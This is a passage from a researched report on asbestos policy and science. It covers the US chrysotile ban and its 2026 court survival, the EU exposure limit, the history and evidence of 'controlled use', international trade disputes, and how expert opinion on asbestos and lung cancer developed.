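In March 2024 the EPA used the amended law to ban the remaining uses of chrysotile, including chlor-alkali diaphragms, sheet gaskets, brake blocks for oilfield equipment and replacement car brakes. Companies have from a few months to several years to stop, depending on the use. The EPA began to reconsider the rule in 2025, but dropped the effort that July and then defended the ban in court.

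Chemical manufacturers, the United Steelworkers and health campaigners all challenged the EPA's asbestos ban in court. The manufacturers argued that it went too far. The union wanted interim protection for more of the people who install and remove asbestos gaskets, and the campaigners wanted the EPA to ban more types and uses of asbestos. Bloomberg Law's *Appeals Court Seeks Standing Evidence in EPA’s Asbestos Case* (2026) reports that when the Fifth Circuit heard the case in June 2026, Judge Edith Brown Clement told the lawyers, "We need some standing." To have standing, whoever sues must have suffered, or be about to suffer, a concrete injury.

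On 19 November 2026 the court dismissed every challenge in *Texas Chemistry Council v. EPA* because none of the challengers had proved standing. The workers' compensation lawyer Jon Gelman (2026), in *No Standing, Asbestos Ban Stands*, explains why each one failed to do so. The manufacturers' associations had not shown which companies were members when they sued. The union described thousands of exposed workers but did not name one. A firefighters' union branch cited federal data showing that firefighters have twice the general population's rate of mesothelioma, but the judges considered its claim of increased risk too speculative.

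Requiring proof of imminent harm suits asbestos badly, since someone who breathes it today may be unable to show a court any harm for 30 years. In this case, though, the requirement protected the ban, which Gelman notes is the first asbestos ban under TSCA to survive an appeal. The judges did not rule on the EPA's evidence, so the decision neither endorses nor rejects the science behind the ban.

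The 2024 rule does not cover asbestos already in buildings. The EPA had tried to leave this material out of its risk evaluation, but another appeals court ruled in 2019 that it could not. In a second evaluation, finished in 2024, the agency found that disturbing old asbestos without protection poses an unreasonable risk, which obliged it to write a second rule. It missed the deadline for that rule, and the Asbestos Disease Awareness Organization, a campaign group, sued.

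In June 2026 the EPA asked builders, owners and others for information on who disturbs old asbestos, how often and under what conditions. It promised to publish a proposal by 3 June 2027, and a final rule would come later. In 1986 OSHA predicted that demolition, renovation and removal would be the main source of exposure for the next 20 to 40 years, a period that ends before the EPA's proposal is due.

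### The European limit

Companies in the European Union may no longer sell new asbestos products, so the exposure limit there mainly protects people who remove or disturb old ones. Sources usually give the limit since December 2025 as 0.01 f/ml, a tenth of the American limit. OSHA did not assess levels this low, but if its model holds there, 45 years of exposure at 0.01 f/ml would cause about 0.3 cancer deaths per 1,000 workers.

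The European Chemicals Agency prepared the scientific report for the revision. It updated earlier risk assessments, including those of four member states that had already lowered their own limits, with studies from the previous ten years. In 2021 BOHS, whose 1968 committee had proposed the British limit, assembled a panel of experts to review a draft. BOHS's *Faculty of Asbestos Assessment and Management (British Occupational Hygiene Society) Response* sets out their objections, of which three concern the science:

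- Old measurements. Most of the readings that determine how steeply risk rises with dose came from other instruments, and researchers had to convert them into fibre counts. The panel found it "simply astonishing" that part of the report seemed to assume that researchers had counted fibres all along. Even for recent Chinese and Russian studies, the conversions used only a few tens of paired samples.
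- The shape of the curve. The agency estimated risks at 4 and 0.4 fibre-years, equivalent to forty years at 0.1 and 0.01 f/ml. The panel suspected that these estimates depended heavily on the points at which the agency had allowed its fitted curve to bend.
- Fibre types. The European Commission had asked whether different kinds of asbestos needed different limits, and the panel thought the report had not properly explored this.

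The panel thought one study had understated workers' exposure, perhaps by a factor of 1.47, which would make each fibre look more dangerous than it is. But it also thought the agency's adjustment for excess risk at zero exposure could make the final estimate too low. The criticisms therefore do not show that the agency overestimated the risk.

The panel's practical objection, which is harder to answer, was that workers cannot enforce the right a limit gives them if the limit is too low to measure routinely. OSHA gave much the same reason for stopping at 0.1. The agency's report cited readings from French worksites, most of them asbestos removal or waste-handling sites. The median was 0.025 f/ml, two and a half times the new limit, and more than a quarter of the readings exceeded even the old one. The panel advised caution about these figures because only about a tenth of the measurements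 were meant to test compliance with the eight-hour limit.

Air samples also do not measure how much asbestos a worker's mask filters out. The panel expected a lower limit to lead to more use of respirators, including more complicated ones, which bring risks of heat stress, poor vision and falls. It recommended that removal crews also carry simple particle counters, which give an immediate reading. Like the old impinger, these cannot distinguish asbestos from other dust. The panel thought this hardly mattered for detecting failed controls, because a failure nearly always releases other dust along with the asbestos, so the crew would know at once.

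## Controlled use of chrysotile, from Quebec to today's trade

The European limit mainly protects people who remove old asbestos. Elsewhere, above all in Asia, companies still turn about a million tonnes of new asbestos a year into roofing sheets, pipes and other products. All of it is chrysotile, and the industry says that people can work with it safely if they control the dust. Whether that is true depends on whether chrysotile causes cancer, how much cancer a given dose causes, and whether the people who handle the products can keep the dose low. Both sides often argue as if answering one of these questions answered the others.

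### How controlled use became a policy

After South African doctors linked mesothelioma with crocidolite in 1960, manufacturers had a motive to distinguish chrysotile from the other types. The historians Tweedale and McCulloch (2004), in *Chrysophiles versus Chrysophobes*, quote a 1968 letter in which Turner and Newall assured a worried buyer that white asbestos "has not been similarly implicated". (McCulloch had earlier consulted for plaintiffs' lawyers in a case against Cape.) By 1969 British companies had stopped importing crocidolite, partly because the new regulations made it uneconomic.

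The types of asbestos were hard to keep separate in practice. Asbestos-cement manufacturers added crocidolite to their chrysotile because fresh sheets warped without it, and the South African mine that supplied the world's amosite processed it together with crocidolite.

In 1970 North American companies founded the Asbestos Information Association at the headquarters of Johns-Manville. It planned to smear Selikoff and then "start to tell the chrysotile story and discredit other fibers". QAMA, the Quebec mining companies' association, had even more at stake, since Canadian shipments were worth more than $160 million a year. By 1972 it had spent over $2 million on research. It accepted confidentially that the three commercial types of asbestos were "in the same boat", but argued publicly that Canadian miners breathed pure chrysotile under responsible management, whereas American insulators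 had breathed a mixture.

Governments accepted parts of this argument. In the late 1970s, the British authorities agreed that chrysotile rarely caused mesothelioma, and the Simpson Committee recommended an exposure limit for it five times the limit for crocidolite.

Controlled use gained international standing in June 1986, when the International Labour Organization adopted Convention 162, on safety in the use of asbestos. Governments that ratify it must pass laws to prevent or control exposure, set exposure limits, and prohibit crocidolite and sprayed asbestos, with some exceptions. They must also require safer substitutes where necessary and practicable. A country could therefore comply either by banning chrysotile or by regulating it. Defenders of the trade treated the convention as an endorsement of regulation. According to the *Chrysotile Asbestos Factsheet*, the organization's annual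 conference in 2006 called for an end to future use of asbestos and resolved that nobody should cite the convention to justify continued use.

In France, a standing committee on asbestos, the Comité permanent amiante, promoted controlled use from 1982 to 1995. Its members were industry representatives, officials, trade unionists and scientists. It had no legal status, and a public relations firm that worked for the industry ran its secretariat. The committee pressed for cleaner factories, but it also supplied the government with apparently independent advisers who favoured continued use. France banned asbestos only in 1997, after its national medical research institute had reviewed the evidence.

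In 1999 Canada produced 345,000 tonnes of asbestos, over 18% of world output, and exported most of it to Asia, Africa and Latin America. The industry employed only about 1,500 people by then. The Chrysotile Institute in Montreal advocated for the industry, and *The Case for a Global Ban on Asbestos* (LaDou, Castleman and colleagues, 2010) describes it as a registered lobby group. Baur and Frank write that the Canadian government also used research by industry-linked scientists to promote sales.

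### Whether chrysotile causes cancer

The first working groups on asbestos at the International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC) included industry representatives, and in 1973 they gave a cautious evaluation. In 1976, a more independent group concluded that all types of asbestos caused lung cancer and mesothelioma. Another group reached the same conclusion about chrysotile specifically in 1987.

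The asbestos industry funded the largest study of people exposed mainly to chrysotile. In 1966 J. Corbett McDonald, a professor at McGill University in Montreal, began to follow about 11,000 people who had worked in the Quebec mines and mills. McDonald denied that the institute behind the work was an industry initiative, but Tweedale and McCulloch found that QAMA's documents contradict him. The funding is a reason to scrutinize the study's reassuring results, but not to doubt those unwelcome to the industry, which included an excess of lung cancer among the most heavily exposed men. By the end of 1992 about 8,000 of the men had died, 38 of them from mesothelioma.

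McDonald and others attributed these mesotheliomas to tremolite, an amphibole that typically makes up about 1% of commercial chrysotile. If they were right, chrysotile from a mine without tremolite would not cause the disease. This is plausible because amphiboles seem to be much more dangerous, but miners in Italy who worked with tremolite-free chrysotile also developed mesothelioma. Switching to tremolite-free chrysotile would also help workers only if companies could buy it. Peter Elmes, the physician who had privately criticised Turner and Newall's factories, favoured using it. The company's managers answered that the mines gave no guarantees and that cost was the managers' main consideration.

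For lung cancer, the tremolite argument is weaker still. *Cancer Mortality in Chinese Chrysotile Asbestos Miners* (Wang, Yano and colleagues, 2013) followed 1,539 men at China's largest chrysotile mine, in Qinghai province, from 1981 to 2006, with none lost to follow-up. Lung cancer killed 56 of them, compared with about 12 expected from national rates. A Japanese laboratory tested the mine's asbestos with a method that could detect 0.1% tremolite and found none.

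About 85% of the men smoked, so the overall excess is not all due to asbestos. But the risk also rose steeply with dose among the smokers:

| Estimated exposure of smokers (fibre-years) | Lung cancer deaths | Ratio to the number expected |
|---|---|---|
| Under 20 | 5 | 1.1 |
| 20 to under 100 | 12 | 4.4 |
| 100 to under 450 | 16 | 10.9 |
| 450 or more | 20 | 18.7 |

Smoking could produce this pattern only if the men in the dustiest jobs also smoked far more than the others. Only three of the 237 non-smokers died of lung cancer, too few to show much by themselves.

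It is close to settled that chrysotile can cause lung cancer. For mesothelioma, an expert panel in Helsinki agreed in 1997 that chrysotile causes the disease but is less potent than the amphiboles. Some scientists continued to disagree, including J. C. Wagner, who had led the South African study of 1960 and testified in 1990 that "chrysotile does not cause mesothelioma". From 1986 until 2001 the American company Owens-Illinois paid him a monthly retainer, probably more than $300,000 in all, which neither he nor the company disclosed. Anyone weighing his opinion needed to know about the payments, though they do not prove that he was wrong.

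### How potent it is

In 1997 the McGill researchers concluded that, judged by mortality, exposures below 300 mppcf-years had been "essentially innocuous", apart from a small risk of dust disease or mesothelioma. A miner would have had to work for 60 years at the old American limit of 5 mppcf to reach that dose.

Textile workers in Charleston, South Carolina, also worked mainly with chrysotile, yet estimates of their extra lung cancer risk per fibre-year are tens of times the figure for the Quebec miners. McDonald called this difference a mystery, and he and his colleagues suggested that oil in the Charleston plant might explain it. Another possible reason is that textile mills bought the longest fibres, which seem to be more dangerous. Researchers may also have overestimated the miners' exposure when they converted old particle counts, which would make the miners' risk per fibre look too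 low. Revised exposure estimates for the Quebec cohort were still being published in 2025.

The most influential attempt to reconcile such results is *The quantitative risks of mesothelioma and lung cancer* (2000), by Hodgson and Darnton, two epidemiologists at the British Health and Safety Executive. It compared published studies for which there was at least an estimate of the workers' average exposure.

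| Type | Mesothelioma risk for the same exposure (chrysotile = 1) | Extra lung cancer risk per fibre-year |
|---|---|---|
| Chrysotile | 1 | 0.1%, at most 0.5% |
| Amosite | 100 | about 5% |
| Crocidolite | 500 | about 5% |

Hodgson and Darnton judged the Charleston results untypically high. Groups of workers who had breathed a mixture of chrysotile and amphiboles generally had an extra lung cancer risk below 1% per fibre-year, lower than expected if chrysotile were as potent as the Charleston results implied. They therefore set their best estimate for chrysotile at 0.1% per fibre-year, a tenth of the figure OSHA had used in 1986 for all asbestos.

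Opponents of chrysotile reject the table. *The hazards of chrysotile asbestos* (1999), a review that supports a worldwide ban, puts the mesothelioma risk from crocidolite at only two to four times that from chrysotile, and the lung cancer risk as equal. Baur and Frank object that Hodgson and Darnton relied on studies that misclassified workers' exposure. They cite later work by Lenters, Burdorf and colleagues, who attributed the apparent differences between fibre types mainly to poor exposure estimates.

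This disagreement greatly affects the share of mesotheliomas attributed to chrysotile. Among workers who breathed 95 fibres of chrysotile for every 5 of crocidolite, chrysotile would cause about 4% of mesotheliomas if crocidolite were 500 times as potent, but about 86% if crocidolite were three times as potent.

The data on the Chinese miners don't fit the low estimate for lung cancer well. Even if every smoker in the two middle groups had received the highest dose in his group, each fibre-year would have added at least 2% to his risk, twenty times Hodgson and Darnton's best estimate. But the doses are doubtful. Wang and colleagues calculated them from the weight of dust in the air, using an equation based on 35 paired samples. They report an average of 800 milligrams of dust per cubic metre in the 1980s, which their equation converts to about 240 f/ml. A man who worked for one year at that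 level would have received 240 fibre-years, more than the 212 estimated for the average man's entire career. Not everyone worked in the dustiest places, but the true doses may have been much higher than the estimates, in which case each fibre-year added less risk.

Estimates of potency still vary widely, mostly because exposure records are poor. The evidence suggests that chrysotile is considerably less likely than crocidolite to cause mesothelioma. Support is much weaker for any particular ratio between the two, or for a large difference in lung cancer risk.

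### Whether people can control it

A weak carcinogen can still kill many people if they breathe a lot of it. LaDou and colleagues report that Quebec's public health institute has published 15 reports, all showing that the province failed to achieve controlled use. Quebec should have provided the best evidence that the policy works, because it had long experience, a wealthy government and an industry with a strong interest in making it succeed. Pat Martin, a Canadian member of parliament and former asbestos miner, asked how developing countries could be expected to do better.

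China's legal limit in 2006 was 0.8 f/ml. That year the main workshops of the Qinghai mine averaged about 16 f/ml, twenty times the limit, and one of the two milling plants averaged 26. Wang and colleagues also cite dust measurements from outside the workshops, including at a local primary school.

Elmes thought that even the spinning of chrysotile could continue in "a few, very sophisticated, safe factories", though he did not say where these were. Such a factory may well be possible, but it would not protect the builders and householders who cut, drill and eventually demolish asbestos cement, which made up more than 85% of world asbestos consumption by 2010.

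In an experiment published in 2026, Perry, Kissell and Paustenbach measured the fibres released by cutting old cement pipe with a petrol-driven saw. The pipe contained chrysotile and some crocidolite. Nolan and Schachtman summarise the experiment in an appendix to their submission to the EPA. Laboratory staff first counted the fibres in the air samples in 2016, and the published figures include a stricter recount from 2026. On the recount, the air contained an average of 0.8 f/ml above ground and 10.6 f/ml in a trench, where nearly nine tenths of the fibres were chrysotile. At the trench level, a worker without a mask reaches the full day's exposure allowed under the American limit of 0.1 f/ml in less than five minutes.

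The experimenters concluded that others had probably overestimated the risk for most pipe workers, because few would have used a power saw regularly and snapping the pipe by hand releases far less dust. This may be true of the average worker, but it also means that safety depends on which tool a worker uses in a trench, where no hygienist is likely to be measuring the air.

### The French ban at the World Trade Organization

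Judges had to assess this argument when Canada challenged the French ban. World Trade Organization (WTO) rules let a country restrict imports when necessary to protect health. Canada argued that a ban was unnecessary because controlled use would protect French workers with less harm to trade. Canada had little to lose in France itself, but Tweedale and McCulloch write that the industry saw the case as a way to advertise chrysotile to its remaining customers.

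A WTO panel ruled for France in 2000, and the WTO's Appellate Body upheld the ban in March 2001. The panel found that nobody had demonstrated that controlled use was effective. It was especially sceptical about building sites and home repairs, since builders and amateurs were the main users of asbestos cement and nobody could supervise them all. Even people who followed the rules might breathe enough asbestos to run a significant risk. The Appellate Body held that France, having decided to halt the spread of asbestos disease, could not reasonably be expected to adopt a measure that would let the risk continue.

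The WTO ruling let France choose a high level of protection and found that controlled use would not provide it. The ruling would not oblige a government that chose a lower level to ban asbestos, so LaDou and colleagues go a little too far when they write that the WTO accepted that controlled use is a fallacy. Still, Canada chose to bring the case and had every opportunity to present evidence that controlled use worked outside factories, and it did not persuade the panel.

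Britain had banned crocidolite and amosite in the mid-1980s, and it extended the ban to chrysotile in November 1999, while the case was under way. Australia followed at the end of 2003. By 2010, 52 countries, including every member of the European Union, had banned all types of asbestos. Canada's last mines stopped work in 2011, and the country banned asbestos at the end of 2018.

Exports can continue for years after a ban. Brazil's Supreme Federal Court ruled in 2017 that mining, selling and using asbestos were unconstitutional, and it upheld the ruling in February 2023. The country's only producer still reported export sales of 166,890 tonnes in 2024, according to the US Geological Survey. In August 2024 the state of Goiás gave the industry five years to stop, but that period begins only when the company and the state agree on a plan to close the mine, which they had not done by the end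 of September 2025.

### The Rotterdam Convention

The Rotterdam Convention, a treaty in force since 2004, covers trade in hazardous chemicals. If its members list a chemical, exporters may send it only to countries whose governments have received information about the dangers and had the chance to refuse it. Listing does not ban a chemical, a point delegates repeated about several pesticides in 2025 (draft report, Rotterdam Convention 2025).

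The treaty's scientific committee has recommended chrysotile for listing, and the members agreed in 2006 that it met the criteria. But listing requires consensus, and Chemistry World's *Chrysotile will not be added to Rotterdam Convention's list of hazardous substances* notes that a single country can block it. Some countries blocked the listing at each meeting in the table.

| Meeting | Countries that opposed listing |
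|---|---|
| 2008 | Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan, Russia, Vietnam, Zimbabwe |
| 2011 | Canada, Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan, Ukraine, Vietnam, possibly others |
| 2017 | India, Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan, Russia, Syria, Zimbabwe |
| 2019 | Cuba, India, Iran, Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan, Pakistan, Russia, Syria, Venezuela, Zimbabwe |
| 2023 | India, Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan, Pakistan, Russia, Zimbabwe |

The names for 2008 come from LaDou and colleagues, and those for 2011 from Insurance Journal (2011). The source for 2019 is *Rotterdam Convention Meeting Concludes in Favour of Chrysotile Asbestos* (2019), a press release from the International Alliance of Trade Union Organisations "Chrysotile", which was on the winning side. The campaigner Kazan-Allen names the six for 2023 in *UN Convention Defiled*.

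In 2023, supporters of listing tried to get round the veto by proposing a new annex for chemicals that had met the criteria but failed to win consensus. The annex would have applied only to countries that ratified it. The proposal needed a three-quarters majority and narrowly missed it.

The most recent attempt to list chrysotile was on 7 May 2025 in Geneva. Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 28 April* (2025) describes a short discussion in which many countries supported the listing and six opposed it. The members held no formal vote and moved the item to the agenda of their next meeting. The day before, Kazakhstan had proposed letting the members drop any item left unfinished after three ordinary meetings. HEJSupport's *Outcomes of the Triple Conference of the Parties to the Chemical Conventions* gives chrysotile as an example of an item this would have affected. The countries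 blocking the listing could then have ended the discussion for good. Kazakhstan withdrew the proposal after a debate.

The six opponents are a small minority of the 167 members, but they include large producers and buyers. They say the product is safe, so it may seem odd that they strongly oppose a rule that only requires informed consent. One delegate's comment in the 2025 debate on the weedkiller paraquat may explain why. He accepted that listing a chemical was not a ban but thought it could act as an indirect barrier to trade.

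### Who still mines and uses it

Four countries account for nearly all known production. The figures for Russia, the largest producer, are disputed. The table compares the February 2026 edition of the American statistics with the previous edition, USGS (2025).

| Country | 2024 output in tonnes, 2025 edition | 2024 output in tonnes, 2026 edition | 2025 estimate in tonnes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russia | 600,000 | 306,900 | 310,000 |
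| China | 200,000 | 250,000 | 250,000 |
| Kazakhstan | 210,000 | 225,700 | 250,000 |
| Brazil | 160,000 | 166,890 | 150,000 |
| World | about 1,200,000 | 949,000 | 960,000 |

In the newer edition, Russian output appears to have collapsed. Citing an unnamed informed source, Kazan-Allen (2026) reports in *A Peek behind Russia's Asbestos Curtain* that the fall was "a bit of a mirage". Newer data apparently show Russia producing at its usual level. Kazan-Allen campaigns for a worldwide ban and would have welcomed a collapse, which makes her report more credible. Still, the evidence is one anonymous source, and USGS's *Revision History for U.S. Geological Survey Mineral Commodity Summaries 2026* (2026) lists no correction to the asbestos figures up to 27 May.

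If Russia produced about 600,000 tonnes in 2025, the world total would be about 1.25 million tonnes instead of 960,000. This would fit the agency's earlier estimate that the world used between 1.1 and 1.4 million tonnes a year from 2015 to 2024. The trade has shrunk from about 2 million tonnes in 2000, but on these figures it has been roughly stable for a decade.

Most of the asbestos goes into cement pipes, roofing sheets and other building materials in Asia. In 2010, LaDou and colleagues named China as by far the largest consumer, followed by Russia and India. The United States used only about 50 tonnes in 2025, all from stockpiles. Russian asbestos sold for $480 to $500 a tonne between 2022 and 2025. At that price, a year's world output would be worth about $600 million, which is small for a world industry but matters a great deal to a few mining towns.

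### The two sides today

The International Chrysotile Association promotes controlled use worldwide. Baur and Frank write that its money comes from mining companies in Russia, Kazakhstan and Zimbabwe and from asbestos industrialists in India and Mexico. Some workers' representatives also support controlled use. The Moscow-based union alliance that welcomed the 2019 result called chrysotile "the safest commercial fibre", and its members' jobs depend on the trade.

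Nolan and Schachtman gave the most detailed recent defence of controlled use in their August 2026 submission to the EPA, on behalf of a New York research foundation. Schachtman is a lawyer. Nolan co-edited the 2001 volume that the submission cites as evidence that controlled use has long worked in many parts of the world. They argue that regulators have judged chrysotile on evidence from amphiboles, which are no longer mined, and from workers who breathed far more dust than the law now allows. They consider it established that chrysotile can be used safely, and they consider a ban on it merely symbolic.

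Their central figure is 0.067 cancer deaths per 1,000 workers after 45 years at 0.1 f/ml, about a fiftieth of OSHA's estimate of 3.4. They base it on Hodgson and Darnton's work, but they assume that nobody smokes. Their lung cancer figure, 0.022 deaths per 1,000 against a background of 8, also implies an extra risk of about 0.06% per fibre-year, below Hodgson and Darnton's best estimate of 0.1%.

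The table shows how much these choices matter. The two middle rows keep Nolan and Schachtman's figure for mesothelioma but use Hodgson and Darnton's estimates for lung cancer. As in OSHA's calculation, the workforce in these rows has about 50 lung cancer deaths per 1,000 workers from other causes.

| Assumptions | Cancer deaths per 1,000 workers after 45 years at 0.1 f/ml |
|---|---|
| Nolan and Schachtman: chrysotile, no smokers | 0.067 |
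| Chrysotile, ordinary workforce, 0.1% per fibre-year | 0.27 |
| Chrysotile, ordinary workforce, 0.5% per fibre-year | 1.2 |
| OSHA: all types, ordinary workforce | 3.4 |

Nolan and Schachtman are probably right that OSHA's figure is too high for pure chrysotile, if Hodgson and Darnton are right about potency. But they compare their result with a target of one death per 1,000, which they attribute to NIOSH, and say the risk from chrysotile is 15 times lower. With smokers included, the risk is about four times lower than the target at the best estimate and no lower at the highest. The 26 study summaries in their appendix omit the Qinghai miners, whose results suggest the opposite, and list the pipe-cutting experiment twice.

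They also note that only three of 2,002 deaths in three American groups of chrysotile workers were from mesothelioma, a slightly lower proportion than among all American men. But the general population is a poor comparison because it includes shipyard workers and insulators, and with so few cases, the true rate could be more than twice the general one.

The best-known call for a worldwide ban comes from the Collegium Ramazzini, an international society of specialists in occupational and environmental medicine. *The hazards of chrysotile asbestos* lists the society's three reasons: safer substitutes are readily available, controlled use is not possible, and the health risks are unacceptable in rich and poor countries alike. WHO says the most efficient way to eliminate asbestos disease is to stop using every type of asbestos. Neither body sells asbestos or substitutes, but individual experts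 on both sides have financial ties. LaDou and colleagues describe a 2010 conference that lawyers for sick workers and lawyers for companies had both paid scientists to attend.

Of the opponents' arguments, the one about substitutes depends least on disputed dust records. Nolan and Schachtman say there is little or no evidence that the replacements are safer. LaDou and colleagues answer that nearly all the plastic and cellulose fibres in modern cement sheets are more than 10 micrometres thick, too thick to reach deep into the lung. If so, a government can choose roofing materials without knowing whether chrysotile is 3 or 500 times less potent than crocidolite.

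Nolan and Schachtman answer most evidence of harm by saying that it comes from old, heavy exposures. They know of no study of workers exposed only after 1994, when the American limit fell to 0.1 f/ml, and say this is because very few people have been exposed since. They add that 32 years is long enough for the results to show. But 32 years is also the median latency of mesothelioma, so even among people first exposed in 1994, about half of the cases would not yet have appeared.

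## How far the experts agreed, and why they were wrong

Asbestos companies that faced lawsuits often said they had followed the medical opinion of their day. This defence works only if doctors agreed. They largely agreed about asbestosis, and after 1930 few doubted that asbestos dust scarred the lungs. But they disagreed for at least twenty years about whether it caused lung cancer. The German government ruled on that question in 1943, decades before Britain offered even limited compensation for the disease.

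### Published opinion from 1935 to 1961

In 1991 the epidemiologist Philip Enterline reviewed opinions on asbestos and cancer published between 1934 and 1965. The table shows how far opinions differed during those years. Proctor's *The Nazi War on Cancer* (1999) and Cureton's *Squamous Cell Carcinoma Occurring in Asbestosis of the Lung* (1948) report most of the statements in it.

| Year | Writer | Opinion on asbestos and lung cancer |
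|---|---|---|
| 1935 | Lynch and Smith | One autopsy suggested a link |
| 1938 | Koelsch | Twelve known cases were suggestive, but not proof |
| 1938 | Teleky | "Extremely likely" that asbestosis predisposes people to lung cancer |
| 1938 | Nordmann | An established hazard for asbestos workers |
| 1943 | Homburger | Nineteen known cases gave no reliable answer |
| 1943 | Wedler | Significantly more lung cancer in autopsies of people with asbestosis |
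| 1947 | Kennaway and Kennaway | Left the question open |
| 1955 | Doll | A specific industrial hazard |
| 1956 | American epidemiologists | Too few cases and too little data |
| 1961 | *Journal of the American Medical Association* | "No epidemiological evidence" of a link |

The doubters in the table thought the evidence was insufficient, but none claimed to have shown that asbestos was harmless. A committee that ignored cancer when it set a limit was therefore not following a consensus.

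The 1961 statement is the hardest to excuse. The same journal had listed asbestos among known or suspected causes of occupational cancer in 1944 and 1949, and Doll's study of 113 men had been in print for six years. That study was certainly epidemiological evidence, though a reader might have found the sample too small to settle the matter.

In a 1975 lecture, *Pott and the prospects for prevention*, Doll described how opinion had changed. Doctors paid little attention to the American case of 1935. Suspicion grew with Merewether's autopsy figures in 1949 and Gloyne's figures in 1951. Doll considered the link proved by his own study in 1955. Proctor puts agreement in Britain and the United States about ten years later. Both dates could be right, because Doll described when the evidence became sufficient, and Proctor when most experts accepted it.

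The suspicion also appeared outside specialist journals. *Global Asbestos Disaster* notes that the International Labour Office mentioned cancer in connection with asbestos in a 1938 supplement to its encyclopedia of occupational health. The US Public Health Service team proposed 5 mppcf that same year.

### German recognition

The German doctors of 1938 had little evidence. According to Proctor, Martin Nordmann, a pathologist in Hanover, added two cases, bringing the world total to six. Koelsch counted twelve that year, which suggests that the total depended on which cases a writer accepted. Nordmann estimated that about 12% of people with asbestosis developed lung cancer.

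This estimate is close to the 13% and 14% that Merewether and Gloyne later found in autopsies, but it was based on too few cases to be established. If it came from six cancers in 50 autopsies, for example, the true share could plausibly have been from 5% to 24%. The bottom of that range is below the 6.9% that Gloyne found in people with silicosis, which nobody at the time regarded as an established cause of lung cancer.

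German pathologists also argued that asbestos caused lung cancer because the tumours usually arose where inhaled fibres collected, especially in the lower parts of the lungs. They were right about the cause, but this part of their reasoning has not held up. Klebe and colleagues conclude from later research that lung cancers in people exposed to asbestos arise in the same places as other lung cancers.

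The German authorities acted on the suspicion anyway. In 1937 the Labour Ministry helped set up a committee on asbestosis under the physician Ernst Baader. In August 1940 the committee issued guidelines that specified acceptable dust levels, recommended ways to reach them, and barred anyone under 18 from working with asbestos. The committee accepted that asbestos caused cancer and restated the danger in the guidelines, but it chose to control the dust instead of prohibiting the material.

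Kazan-Allen writes in *Asbestos and Lung Cancer* that the German government made asbestosis "in connection with cancer of the lung" a compensable disease on 29 January 1943. This wording excluded people who developed lung cancer without asbestosis. Proctor writes that the government recognised mesothelioma too, but the wording Kazan-Allen quotes does not mention it. The normal protections for workers did not cover the prisoners and forced labourers who did many of the dirtiest jobs in German industry.

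Official recognition did little to protect German workers after the war. *Asbestos-Related Disorders in Germany* (Baur, 2018) reports that consumption rose to about 260,000 tonnes a year by the 1970s. In the early 1950s, one in ten dust readings from German factories exceeded about 100 f/ml, more than three times the American limit by the usual conversion. West Germany introduced a threshold limit only in 1973, and Germany banned asbestos in 1993, fifty years after the ordinance. Baur largely blames industry lobbying and writes that the industry gave the Federal Health Agency 2.5 million marks for research that supported the industry's position.

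### Why the warnings carried little weight

Proctor gives the stigma of Nazism as one of two main reasons why Britain and the United States did not follow Germany. He quotes Enterline's remark that "German literature and German laws were not very popular in 1943." Nordmann was a Nazi party member, and Adolf Sorge, his partner in the mouse experiments, was an SS officer.

Stigma cannot fully explain the neglect of the German work, because some British and American scientists knew about it. An American editorial described the mouse experiment in 1949, and Doll cited it in 1955. In 1942, before the worst Nazi crimes were widely known abroad, a German reviewer had already complained that British and American scientists were reluctant to admit the danger. American doctors had also largely ignored Lynch and Smith's case, even though it came from South Carolina.

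Proctor's other reason is that scientists began to demand a different kind of proof. The German doctors had argued from individual patients and autopsies, but the epidemiologists who became influential after the war wanted to compare death rates in large groups. Proctor reports that even in the 1990s Doll ridiculed Nordmann's claim to have proved the link from two cases.

Doll had a point, since a collection of cases doesn't show how many people were at risk. Nineteen lung cancers in people with asbestosis might be far more than expected or about the usual number, depending on how many such people there were and how old they were. Cureton blamed the uncertainty on the small number of asbestos workers and the shortage of published autopsies. He then described one more case, a woman of 37 admitted to a Newcastle hospital in 1945, but another case could not show whether lung cancer was more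 common than expected in people with asbestosis.

The German-born pathologist Wilhelm Hueper, who worked in the United States, objected to the new approach. His *Occupational Tumors* (1942) was the first textbook on cancers caused by work. *Global use of asbestos* credits him with the first definitive statement that asbestos could cause lung cancer, though Wedler had written in a 1939 textbook that there was hardly any doubt about it. Sellers (1997) argues in *Discovering Environmental Cancer* that Hueper was right about some limitations of postwar epidemiology. If a hazard affects only a few hundred people in scattered factories, an observant doctor may notice it long before anyone can assemble enough cases for a statistical study.

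Hueper's approach would also have produced false alarms, because two unusual cases seen by the same doctor may be a coincidence. But such cases can justify cleaner air or a proper study even when they don't prove a cause.

A small study of asbestos workers could have been reliable. Doll found 11 lung cancers where he expected 0.8. With a quarter of his data, he would probably have found about three where he expected 0.2, and chance alone would produce three or more in only about one in 900 such studies. Researchers mainly needed a list of long-serving workers whose deaths they could trace. Companies had such lists, and the British factory inspectorate may have had one too. Before 1930, Merewether had examined 133 workers with at least ten years' service. If the inspectorate kept their names, it could have followed them through the 1930s and 1940s without asking any company for permission.

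### The historians' dispute

In 1998 the journal *Medical History* printed two consecutive articles on the British asbestos industry. Bartrip (1998), in *Too little, too late?*, examined the 1931 regulations. *Protecting the Workers*, by Tweedale and Philip Hansen, examined the medical board that dealt with sick asbestos workers. Their disagreement is part of a larger debate over whether concealment or the limits of what was known at the time better explains the slow response to asbestos disease.

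Tweedale, Jock McCulloch, Barry Castleman and David Egilman emphasise concealment and dependence on company data. Their best evidence is the correspondence in which executives and company lawyers tried to limit what researchers published. In *Double Standards*, McCulloch and Tweedale (2004) also write that the leading British companies had sophisticated knowledge of asbestos disease by the 1960s but made little attempt to apply it at their mines in South Africa. If the same companies took precautions in Britain, they could not easily claim that they neglected them in South Africa out of ignorance.

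Peter Bartrip gives more weight to what people could have known. In *History of asbestos related disease* (2004), he writes that until the 1960s the British regulations "appeared to have addressed the problem effectively". Part of his evidence is that researchers discovered only late that asbestos causes mesothelioma and endangers workers outside the dustiest parts of factories. Deaths from asbestosis after 1931 did not necessarily show that the regulations were failing, since many of those who died had started work before the regulations.

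But the appearance was less convincing by 1955, when Doll reported an excess of lung cancer at Rochdale. Even in the 1930s, not everyone thought the authorities had handled asbestos well. Thomas Legge, a former chief medical inspector of factories, wrote in 1934 that opportunities to discover and prevent the disease "were badly missed", though he said he was judging with later knowledge (quoted in Gee and Greenberg, *Asbestos: from 'magic' to malevolent mineral*).

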